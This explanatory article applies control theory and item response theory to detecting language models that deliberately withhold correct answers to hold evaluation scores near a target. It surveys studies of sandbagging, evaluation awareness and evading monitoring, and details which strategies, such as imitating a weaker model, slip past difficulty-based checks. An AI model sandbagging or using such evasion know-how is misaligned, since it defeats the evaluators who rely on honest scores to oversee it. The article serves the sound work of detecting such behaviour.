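# Detecting a model that regulates its own measured scores toward a target

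## How a held score differs from an honest one

Developers test what a large language model can do by giving it a set of questions or tasks and reporting the percentage it gets right. Such a test is called an evaluation, or a benchmark when many laboratories use the same one. Developers use most evaluations to compare models or track progress. Some evaluations look for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems, and on those a low score counts as good news. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* that a low score is evidence of low ability only if the model failed in the way a less able model fails.

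Scores on dangerous capabilities can also prompt action. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for these capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model's development in response. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and proposed "common limits" that laboratories would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

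Pachocki's main measure was pretraining loss, which reflects how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. An ordinary test score depends on that stage and on how the finished model answers each question. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it can answer differently. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour.

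Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical look at research on AI scheming, describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In the other, a model did worse at mathematics after learning that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment.

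A held score is a measured score that the model itself keeps near a chosen level, called the target, by withholding correct answers. The target may also be a ceiling. The honest score is what the same model would get on the same test if it withheld nothing. Holding a score is a specific kind of sandbagging, since a sandbagging model could also fail every question on some subject. Using these terms doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the model, just as we can say a thermostat has a target without supposing that it wants anything.

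### A thermostat for test scores

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature while the weather changes. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting and adjusts the heating or cooling according to the difference. This changes the room's temperature, which the sensor then measures again. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop.

The general vocabulary comes from control theory. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, lists the parts of a control system: a sensed value, a reference value that the controller acts to match, an output (the controller's action), and a disturbance (every other influence on the sensed value). For the room, these are the temperature, the dial setting, the heating, and the combined effect of the weather and open windows. Kennaway does not count a nail as a control system because,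 although it holds things in place against outside forces, it does not use a source of energy to actively push back.

A language model taking a test can have all four parts of a control loop. The sensed value is usually the model's own estimate of how well it is doing, since evaluators rarely show it its score. The reference is the target score. The action is withholding, which means giving a wrong answer or no answer when the model could have given the right one. A disturbance is anything that would change an honest score, such as harder questions, a hint or extra training.

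The arithmetic is short. Let H be the honest score, S the measured score, r the target and u the number of percentage points that the model withholds. Then

S = H − u.

Suppose that the model withholds in proportion to its excess over the target:

u = k(S − r).

Engineers call this proportional control. The number k, the gain, sets how strongly the model reacts. Putting the second equation into the first gives S = H − k(S − r), and collecting the terms in S gives (1 + k)S = H + kr. So

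S = (H + kr)/(1 + k).

The measured score S is a weighted average of the honest score H, with weight 1, and the target r, with weight k. When k is zero, the model withholds nothing and S equals H. As k grows, S approaches r. A disturbance that changes H changes S by only 1/(1 + k) as much.

For example, a model with a target of 55% and a gain of 9 could score 90% on a set of ordinary questions, but it withholds 31.5 points and scores 58.5%. The evaluator then gives it harder questions, on which the model could score 60%. It withholds only 4.5 points and scores 55.5%. The honest score fell by 30 points, but the measured score fell by only 3, so someone who saw only the measured scores would conclude that the second set was only slightly harder than the first.

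The score never quite reaches 55% in this example. Proportional control always leaves a gap, because a model exactly at its target would withhold nothing and its score would rise again. The formula also assumes that the model estimates its own score correctly. If its estimate is e points too high, it withholds too much, and the score is lower by ke/(1 + k) points. With a gain of 9 and an error of 5 points, that is 4.5 points. A higher gain does not help, because it also strengthens the response to the error.

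An evaluator does not know k or r, but can measure how much of a disturbance has gone missing. The compensation ratio does this:

C = 1 − (observed change in score)/(change expected of an honest model).

C is 0 when there is no compensation and 1 when the score does not move at all. In the example, C is 1 − 3/30, or 0.9. In the proportional model, C equals k/(1 + k), where k is the gain, so a gain of 1 gives a C of 0.5 and a gain of 99 gives 0.99. C is above 1 if the score moves in the wrong direction, such as rising when the questions get harder, and negative if the score moves more than expected.

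The compensation ratio can be misleading if its denominator, the expected change in score, doesn't suit the ability of the model being tested. Suppose earlier models fell from 90% to 60% between the two sets of questions, and a new, much stronger model scores 98% and then 96%. Measured against the earlier models' 30-point fall, the new model's compensation ratio is 0.93, even though it has withheld nothing.

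The evaluator does not know that ability, but can take the first measured score at face value and estimate how an honest model with that score would do on the harder set. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that give each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, provides a way to do this. In a simple version, where all the questions in a set are equally hard, a step in difficulty lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for everyone. The step that takes an honest model from 90% to 60% would then take an honest model from 58.5% to about 19%. The suspect's 55.5% looks even stranger against that prediction, and C is about 0.92.

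### Withholding works in one direction only

A model that regulates its score can lower it by withholding correct answers, but it cannot raise it above the honest score H, because it cannot produce answers it doesn't have. So u can never be negative, and the formula holds only while H exceeds the target r. When H is at or below r, withholding answers would not bring the score closer to the target, so the model withholds nothing and S equals H.

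Suppose the evaluator in the example makes the questions harder still, so that the honest score drops from 60% to 40%. The measured score falls from 55.5% to 40%, a drop of 15.5 points against an honest drop of 20, so the compensation ratio is only 0.23. Comparing the easiest set with the hardest gives a measured drop of 18.5 points against an honest drop of 50, for a ratio of 0.63. The model's behavior is the same in both comparisons, but a ratio from a single pair of tests mixes the region where the model can compensate with the region where it can't. A model with a moderate ratio may therefore still regulate its score strongly over part of the range.

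The evaluator could test the model at several levels of difficulty and look for a bend in its scores. While the model is able to score above its target, a held score barely changes with difficulty. Once the tasks are too hard for the model to reach the target, the score falls as an honest one would. Honest scores also flatten, but near 100%, where few marks are left to win, or near the level of guessing, so a score that flattens at 55% needs another explanation.

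A model that holds its score at a fixed target can compensate for any disturbance that helps it, but only up to a point for one that hinders it. A hint raises the model's honest score, and it can still hit the target by underperforming more. A harder test lowers the honest score, and once that falls below the target, the model can no longer compensate. Very hard tests may therefore give the most trustworthy scores for such a model. This doesn't hold if the model lowers its target on harder tests.

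A target close to the model's real ability is therefore also hard to detect. With an honest score of 90%, a target of 88% and a gain of 9, the model withholds only 1.8 points. In most settings a loss that small wouldn't matter, but it would move the model from above to below a threshold of 89%.

### What regulation does to correlations

If a model regulates its scores, correlations in old results, such as between test difficulty and score, may not reveal what affects those scores. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume Faithfulness, which in effect means that where there is causation there will be correlation. Kennaway shows that control systems violate this assumption and that collecting more data does not fix the problem.

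The demonstration is a simulation of a very simple controller. The controlled value is the sum of the controller's action and a disturbance. The disturbance wanders smoothly and at random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a memory of about one second, while the controller needs only about a hundredth of a second to settle after a change. It aims at a constant value of zero. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations came out as follows:

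| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled value | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled value | Yes | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | No, only through the controlled value | −0.999 |

In these simulations, Kennaway treats any correlation smaller than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The two direct causes of the controlled value therefore appear unrelated to it, yet they correlate almost perfectly with each other despite having no direct link. For a held score, that strong correlation would be positive because withheld points are subtracted from the score, so the better the model could do, the more it withholds.

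These numbers apply only partly to language models. Kennaway's controller is an integrating one, which keeps changing its action as long as any error remains, so under a steady disturbance the error shrinks to zero. The formula for S describes a proportional reaction, which leaves some error. It resembles Kennaway's contrasting case of a ball resting in a bowl, where a sideways push moves the ball a little, in proportion to the push. With no chance error, proportional control reduces the slope of the score against the honest score, but the two still correlate perfectly, even at a gain of 99.

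Chance error weakens the correlation between honest and measured scores. If the honest score varies across a series of tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 9 reduces the standard deviation of the held score to 1 point. Suppose each result also has a chance error of 5 points that the model cannot see or correct, which is roughly the error expected for a model scoring near 55% on a test of 100 questions. The correlation then drops to about 0.2, compared with about 0.9 for an honest model with the same chance error. The evaluator does better to first estimate how much the measured score changes with the honest score, with a margin of error, and to treat a missing correlation as weaker evidence.

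White and Pettenuzzo (2010) find the same difference in economic policy rules, which they analyse as controllers acting on an economy in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*. A proportional rule cannot change which of the economy's drifting variables move together in the long run, whereas a rule that also responds to accumulated error can create or remove these long-run relationships. A language model could do something similar within one long test by keeping a running count of its correct answers and failing questions until the count was back in line with its target. It could not keep such a count across separate conversations with no shared memory.

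Kennaway also ran the simulation with a reference value that varied independently of the disturbance. The controlled value followed the reference (correlation 0.998) and was still almost uncorrelated with the disturbance (−0.031). Similarly, if a model had a different target for each test, its scores would vary a good deal from test to test. They wouldn't look suspiciously constant, but the variation would have little to do with how hard the tests were.

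### Friedman's thermostat

Economists name their version of the problem after Milton Friedman, who used a thermostat to argue about monetary policy. The economist Nick Rowe retold it as a story about a car, in a blog post that The American Prospect quoted. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speed stays the same, so the passenger might well conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect speed. Rowe adds, in a passage that Patrick Durusau reproduces, that statistical technique won't help the passenger. If the driver is good, any remaining changes in speed are unrelated to what the driver can see, and a regression recovers only the driver's forecasting mistakes.

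A model that holds its score at a target withholds more of its ability on easy tests and less on hard ones, so its score stays about the same where an honest score would change with difficulty. The evaluator sees the score but can't directly see how much the model is withholding.

Critics of the parable say that it assumes its conclusion. Someone who has seen only a constant speed has no evidence that anything affects speed, and the best model of the data is a constant. The passenger looks foolish only because everyone else already knows what pedals do. If people disagree about whether the pedal affects speed, appealing to a hidden driver doesn't settle the question, and anyone could use the same appeal to defend a theory that the data don't support. The same complaint applies to evaluations, because a suspicious evaluator who counts flat scores as a sign of regulation can find it in any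 model whose scores stay flat.

The complaint is right about flat data taken alone, but Friedman also pointed to an earlier period when the thermostat had worked badly and the effects were visible. Evaluators have better evidence, because they can see other models and earlier versions of the same model score lower as questions get harder. The assumption that harder questions lower an honest score is about as safe as any in this subject. It is still unclear how much they should lower this model's score, which is the same problem as with the denominator of the compensation ratio.

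Regression can still separate the effect of a disturbance from the effect of the control that cancels it, unless the control is perfect. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (Shalizi, 2021) describes a householder who measures the outdoor temperature every morning and sets the heating or cooling to cancel its effect, with small random errors. Given enough data, a regression of indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and the heating control estimates both effects correctly, as equal in size and opposite in sign.

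This seems to contradict Rowe, but the two assume different sources for the leftover variation in the control action. In Shalizi's example, the errors are random and unrelated to anything else that warms the house, so they work like small accidental experiments. Rowe's driver may also be responding to a headwind that the passenger cannot feel. The pedal then moves together with a hidden influence on speed, and the regression gives the wrong answer. Another of Kennaway's simulations suggests that a small hidden influence is enough. With the whole disturbance known, adding it to the action gives the controlled value exactly. When a part making up roughly a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation between that sum and the controlled value fell from 1 to 0.132. An evaluator never sees the withheld points and knows the difficulty of the questions only roughly, so Shalizi's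 method is mostly unavailable.

An evaluator can change the conditions that affect a score instead of only observing it. Kennaway remarks that experiments can uncover the true causes in a control system, though sometimes the sign of a connection is that an imposed change has no effect. Control theorists use this idea in the test for the controlled variable, in which they disturb the quantity a system might be regulating and check whether the system resists. To draw that inference, the evaluator must still know that the disturbance would have affected an unregulated system.

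### Number-holders, imitators and fixed rules

The model described so far is a number-holder, which keeps its total score near 55% whatever the test. A more careful model could be an imitator, which gives the answers, right and wrong, that a plausible weaker model would give. The imitator's score is low, but it still falls when the questions get harder, because the weaker model's score would fall too.

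Gan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they ask whether a reduced score is believable. They compare the reduced model with a naturally smaller one from the same family, and check whether it reaches the requested score, whether it loses accuracy on the hard questions as the smaller model does, and whether it makes the same kinds of mistake. A model that only holds its score at a target needs to pass only the first check, which was by far the easiest to pass in their experiments.

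The model can also decide what to withhold in different ways. It may use feedback, reading the result and correcting it, or follow a rule fixed in advance without looking at the result. Shalizi's householder follows a fixed rule, since the setting depends on the temperature outside and not on the temperature in the room. Some real heating systems use this method, which is called weather compensation. It works well while the rule matches the house, but if someone leaves a window open, the setting doesn't change and the room gets cold.

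Gan and colleagues in effect imposed a fixed rule on a model from outside. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a smaller model's answers and added a single dial to control how strongly this training changed it. They used one batch of reasoning questions to work out which dial setting should give which score. On new questions of the same kind, accuracy missed the requested level by an average of 1.9 points. On two public benchmarks, a single set of dial settings missed by 14.2 points. The method didn't use the new scores to adjust the dial, so the error went uncorrected.

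A model could follow several rules of this sort, and they produce different patterns of scores. The table below shows these patterns for the earlier example, in which the honest score falls from 90% on ordinary questions to 60% on harder ones. In the last column, the evaluator instead gives the model extra training, which would raise its honest score on the ordinary questions from 90% to 95%. The imitator copies an imaginary weaker model that scores 55% on the ordinary questions and 30% on the harder ones.

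| What the model does | Ordinary set | Harder set | Compensation for difficulty | Compensation for extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds nothing | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds 55% by feedback, gain 9 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judges the difficulty beforehand and withholds enough to land on 55% | 55 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Always withholds 35 points | 55 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always spoils 39% of its correct answers | 55 | 36.7 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
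| Imitates a weaker model | 55 | 30 | 0.17 | 1 |

The model that judges difficulty beforehand looks like a perfect regulator until something changes that its rule did not account for. Here, the extra training raises its ability by 5 points, but it still withholds 35, so its score rises by the full 5. If it revised its estimate of its own ability after the training, the 0 in the last column would become a 1.

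The imitator shows the opposite pattern. It compensates so little for changes in difficulty that an evaluator would probably attribute the shortfall to noise. It compensates completely for training, because what the strong model learns does not change how the weak model it imitates would have answered. An evaluator who varied only the difficulty of the questions would not detect it.

A model that withholds a flat 35 points produces the same two ratios as an honest model. The model in that row is sandbagging heavily, but neither disturbance reveals it because its score moves exactly as an honest score would. The compensation ratio detects regulation, so it misses a constant subtraction, which doesn't adjust the score toward a target.

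## How precisely a model can hold its score

To hold its score at 55%, a language model usually has to estimate from the questions alone how well it is doing and how many correct answers to withhold. Errors in these estimates move the score away from the target.

### What holding a score requires

Suppose a model could get 90 of 100 questions right but aims for 55. To hit that target, it has to recognise that it is taking a test. If it recognises only 80 of the questions, gets 55% of those right, and answers the other 20 honestly, it scores about 62.

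The model also needs the target or an estimate of it. If the evaluator keeps the threshold secret, any error in the model's estimate carries over to its score. A model that aims just below an estimated threshold of 65% will hold its score steady above the real threshold if that is 55%.

To hit a target score, the model has to predict how many questions it would get right. If it is aiming for 55 out of 100 and wrongly believes that it can answer every question, it will deliberately get 45 wrong. It will also get some of the other 55 wrong by mistake, so it will score about 50.

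The model then has to get the questions it planned to miss wrong. On a multiple-choice question it only has to choose a different letter, but on a programming task it has to write a program that fails. Each time it accidentally gets one of these questions right, its score rises by a point.

If the evaluator puts every question in a separate conversation, the model can't keep a running count of its correct answers. It can only deliberately answer each question wrong with some fixed probability. Its score then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points on 100 questions and 1.5 points on 1,000. Even randomizing this way may be hard for a model that reasons in much the same way each time. If it makes the same decision in every conversation, it scores either 90 or close to zero.

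A model that keeps a count of its correct answers can still be overconfident. Without feedback on which answers were correct, it can count only the ones it judges correct.

### Recognising the test

Current models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of model conversations, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and GPT-5.4 0.83. Among the models from each of these three companies, the newest did best.

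The order of the three companies is less certain than the general level. Li and colleagues found that the ratings depended partly on which model had written the real conversations, and that this could change the models' order. They also asked the question outright, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises evaluations and reasons about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without saying so. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. A standard benchmark, with its lettered options and fixed answer format, is probably among the easier tests to recognise. Failure to recognise the test is therefore unlikely to be what limits a current frontier model's precision.

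### Knowing the target and giving wrong answers

A model may not lower its score even when it is told the threshold. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave three older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, a folder containing the questions and a document about the test, which warned that accuracy above 50% would lead to the removal of capabilities. This simple warning had very little effect. Claude scored 99.7% on arithmetic, compared with 99.8% when the document said that low scores would be penalised instead.

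Chaudhary then had another model rewrite the warning repeatedly to make it more persuasive. On arithmetic, Claude fell to 26.5%, Llama to 8.3% and GPT-4o-mini to 4%. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, Llama fell to 33.3%, but Claude and GPT-4o-mini stayed above the 50% threshold, at 57.3% and 68.2%. The models don't appear to have aimed carefully for a score just below the threshold. But the rewriting favoured whichever warning produced the largest drop, so the experiment is better evidence that the models could lower their scores than that they couldn't lower them precisely.

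Some failures came after the model had apparently decided to answer wrongly. In one case, GPT-4o-mini's written reasoning settled on a wrong option, $25,300, but the model then submitted the correct one, $23,000. Among questions the models could answer under normal conditions, Chaudhary counted such cases in 4–8% of the arithmetic questions, 24–42% of the school word problems and 42–78% of the science and mathematics questions. The larger figures may be too high, because the classifier counted a model as intending to fail even if its reasoning only showed awareness of the evaluation.

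A weaker model told to underperform may favour certain answer positions instead of deliberately choosing wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a small Llama model that did this. Favouring positions pulls the score towards the level of guessing, whatever the target is.

### Predicting its own success

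Overconfidence has a simple effect on a held score. Let Ĥ be the model's prediction of its honest score H, with r again the target. A model that spoils its answers at the same rate throughout keeps a fraction r/Ĥ of its correct answers, so

S = r × H/Ĥ.

If the prediction is too high, the score falls below the target by the same proportion. When H is 100%, the model cannot be overconfident, so this error does not occur.

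Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, used a more detailed version of this calculation. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of a set of Python tasks, then calculated what each model would score if it aimed for GPT-4.1's score. They did this for a model that sees the whole test in advance and fails only the questions it finds hardest, and for one that sees one question at a time. In both cases, every model would have scored well below the target, and below the honest score of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested. Claude Opus 4 would have done worse than GPT-4o-mini, which evaluators would find odd.

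No model in that study sandbagged; the researchers calculated what would happen if one aimed for a target score. In a later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), they found that all the models overestimated their success on the 1,140 tasks, and that only the Claude family improved as its models became more capable. They concluded that a model would undershoot its target by a margin that was "significant and likely detectable".

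These models are now old. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) give newer figures for tasks that a model does through a computer's command line. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with openly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The last column applies the formula above to their results.

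| Model | Task set | Actual success | Predicted success | Calculated score, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 81% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 71% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 35% |

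With a target of 55%, GLM-5.2 would score about 47% on the first set and 44% on the second. All three models would miss the target by more on the harder set.

The error was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it predicted a success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%. Choosing problems for their high estimates also selects the ones the model overestimates most, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on an ordinary test. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since a conjecture the model resolved had received a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

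A sandbagging model that aims for a target score needs only a good estimate of its average success, and can spoil answers at random. One that imitates a weaker model has to know which questions the weaker model would fail, so it depends much more on ranking. A model could therefore be poor at one kind of sandbagging and passable at the other.

Overconfidence may become less of an obstacle. A model that knew it usually overestimated itself by a fifth could lower its estimate to compensate. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to judge, before it answers, whether it will succeed. Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to what a model can tell about itself. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of self-rating across 12 models and 38 tasks, and found that ratings of effort and ability generally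 predicted failure at least as well as confidence did.

A reasoning model can also work out an answer privately before deciding whether to give it. Barkan and colleagues had to switch reasoning off on the Python tasks to get predictions in advance. With reasoning on, the model only has to judge an answer it already has. That should be easier, but small models can be bad at it too. On one of the command-line tasks, Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

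It is less clear that a model knows its own abilities better than an outside predictor could. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports that recent frontier models can, to a limited degree, detect and act on an internal signal of confidence. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a model has no consistent advantage over other models in predicting its own correctness. If that holds for frontier models, an evaluator could build a predictor that forecasts a suspected model's correctness about as well as the model itself can.

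### Asking for a score, and training for one

The most direct evidence on hitting a requested score comes from Gan and colleagues. They assembled 1,985 questions, split roughly equally among mathematics, programming, multiple-choice reasoning and the use of software tools. They ran six open models on every question, each at two settings, and used the results to estimate each question's difficulty. They then tried four ways of lowering a model's score: telling it to underperform, making its word choice more random, adding noise to its weights, and training it on a weaker model's answers.

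Extra randomness lowered the score on the reasoning questions by at most 13.4 points. Adding noise to the weights changed the score by less than a point until the model suddenly collapsed. The prompted models were told to get a stated percentage of questions right, while the trained model aimed for that percentage of its usual score. Their scores are compared below.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, trained |
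|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | about 90 | 72.2 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | about 90 | 55.9 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 89.6 | 35.6 |
| 20% | 1.2 | not run | not run | 23.7 |

Claude and Gemini tended to turn underperformance on or off rather than adjust its degree. GPT-5.6 completed only the request to score 80%, and it scored 97.2%. Telling it to answer as a beginner student lowered its score to 32%, but 32% was not a requested score.

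These misses probably come from the missing count. The prompt told the models that each question came independently and that they should decide case by case, and a model that makes nearly the same decision every time will produce roughly this pattern. Overconfidence can't explain the misses, because Claude and Gemini could answer nearly every question. Claude could also find wrong answers, since it got almost everything wrong at the 20% request. However, Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work by van der Weij and colleagues in which models hit targets fairly well on tests they could answer completely, so the result may depend on the prompt and the set-up.

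The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the adjustable dial, trained with Qwen3-1.7B as its weaker teacher, did far better. Gan and colleagues tested it on 245 reasoning questions, and it missed by an average of 1.9 points across the 80% and 60% levels. A score on that many questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would often produce a miss that large. The 40% level was at the edge of the dial's range, and the 20% level was beyond it. On tool use, the model missed by 7 points and a larger model missed by 8.

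The experimenters, not the model, turned this dial. They had the answer key, the measured scores and control of the weights, none of which a model has during a test. The 1.9 points therefore show how precisely a developer could set a model's score, but are weak evidence of how precisely the model could set its own. Even the experimenters were less accurate on unfamiliar tests. With the dial fixed at the setting for 60%, the model overshot by 17.4 points on a tool-use benchmark and 11.1 on BigCodeBench, which average to the 14.2-point miss on public benchmarks.

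Gan and colleagues also tried something closer to self-regulation. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for scoring near a requested accuracy and left it to discover how. In three versions of this training, the score moved by at most one or two points. To get the reward, the model had to try wrong answers on questions it could solve, and it never learned to do so in the right proportion. A different reward or a more capable model might still succeed.

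### How exact self-regulation could be now

Feedback on its score would make the task much easier for a model, and a sandbagging test in *Propensities Please* (2026) provides this in full. The model reads that it has reached question 15 of 20 with "accepted so far: 10 · ceiling: 10", and that models with more than 10 correct answers will lose capabilities. It only has to get the current question wrong, without remembering earlier results or estimating its average success. The test measures whether a model will do this, and leaves out most of what would make holding a score difficult.

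Feedback can also improve a model's decisions even if its predictions stay wrong. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid programming tasks, with a penalty for failure, and told them the result of each task they accepted. The models could solve about half of the tasks. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting roughly half of the offers, although its stated chance of success was still too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour.

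These results give a rough estimate of how far a current frontier model would miss a target score. On an easy test in a single conversation, where the model could score 97% but believes it could score 100%, overconfidence would put it less than 2 points below a target of 55%. On a test where its honest score is 60–75%, a model as overconfident as GLM-5.2 would miss by 8 to 11 points. Asking 100 questions in separate conversations adds about 5 points of chance error, even if the model randomises perfectly. When explicitly asked to hit a target under those conditions, Claude Opus 5 missed by 24 points on average.

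The newest models may be able to hold a score more precisely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on evaluations without detection when pushed to evade monitoring, but a model can do that without hitting a particular score. If its only aim is to stay below a threshold, it can allow for its own errors by targeting a score well under it. That lower score may look implausible beside those of weaker models.

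## Checking whether accuracy falls with difficulty as it should

The easiest way to look for a model that regulates its score uses results the evaluator already has. The evaluator sorts the questions from easy to hard, plots the model's accuracy along that order, and compares the curve with those of models that don't regulate their scores and have about the same overall score. An unregulated model that scores 55% gets most of the easy questions right and few of the hard ones, while a model aiming for 55% may get about 55% of both.

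To make this check, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the suspected model, and a prediction of how far the score should fall as difficulty rises if the model is not regulating it.

### Where the expected curve comes from

Human measures of difficulty are a poor guide to which questions language models get wrong. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. An evaluator who sorted questions by such a measure could get a flat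 accuracy curve even from an honest model.

Difficulty estimates based on other models' answers work better. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups of increasing difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, whose answers had not been used in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

Item response theory turns the recorded answers into difficulties. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability P that a model answers a question correctly:

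P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty. Researchers estimate all these values together by choosing the ones that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every question the same discrimination.

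Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% is 0 logits, 60% is 0.41 and 90% is 2.20. With a discrimination of 1, making a question one logit harder lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by one.

A fairly small group of models is enough to rank questions by difficulty, but not to estimate their discrimination. Gan and colleagues, who had answers from six models at two settings each, checked this on artificial data with a group of about that size. Estimated and true values had a rank correlation of about 0.93 for difficulty, but only about 0.60 for discrimination. Gan and colleagues therefore used the difficulties only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard thirds.

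Discrimination estimates are unstable even with a large group of models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to answers from up to 192 models. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that discriminated most when fitted to half the models kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination when refitted to the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values raised this to 68%.

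Discriminations also transfer badly to new conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes choosing questions with estimates from one language and using those questions in another. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the Rasch model gave a correlation of 0.88 with the full results, against 0.78 for the two-parameter formula. The Rasch model is therefore safer for comparing an easy test with a hard one. But it assumes that all questions have the same discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations differed roughly tenfold within every benchmark. The evaluator should not rely on a flat curve that looks suspicious under one formula and normal under the other.

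The models used to estimate question difficulty should not be sandbagging. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a simulation of human tests in which the chance of detecting a careless test-taker fell from 0.96 to 0.76 as the share of careless test-takers rose from 10% to 30%, because their answers distorted the estimates for the questions. Sandbagging models in the reference group could distort the difficulty estimates in the same way. Older and weaker models are safer to include because they are worse at recognising tests.

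The evaluator then picks honest models whose overall score is close to the suspect's. These models should take the test with the same prompt, length limit and grader as the suspect. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026) that item response theory treats mistakes as random once it has allowed for ability, whereas AI systems' accuracy shifts systematically with a question's wording, format and surrounding context. They also note that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss questions with different discriminations, so it is worth matching the models on raw score as well as estimated ability.

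### Two forms of a test

The suspect model scored 58.5% on ordinary questions (the easy form) and 55.5% on harder ones (the hard form). An honest model that gets 90% on the easy form gets 60% on the hard one, so the hard form is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79 logits harder.

An honest but weaker model that scores 58.5% (0.34 logits) on the easy form should therefore drop to 0.34 − 1.79 = −1.45 logits on the hard form. This is the score of about 19% predicted earlier, far below the suspect model's 55.5%.

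Chance can't explain a gap of that size. With 200 questions on each form, the standard error of the difference between the suspect's two scores is

√(0.585 × 0.415/200 + 0.555 × 0.445/200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points. The suspect's score fell by 3 points, give or take 5, when it should have fallen by about 39. The prediction has its own error, because the true score on the easy form could be a few points above or below 58.5%. Allowing for that, the evaluator would still expect between about 15% and 24% on the hard form.

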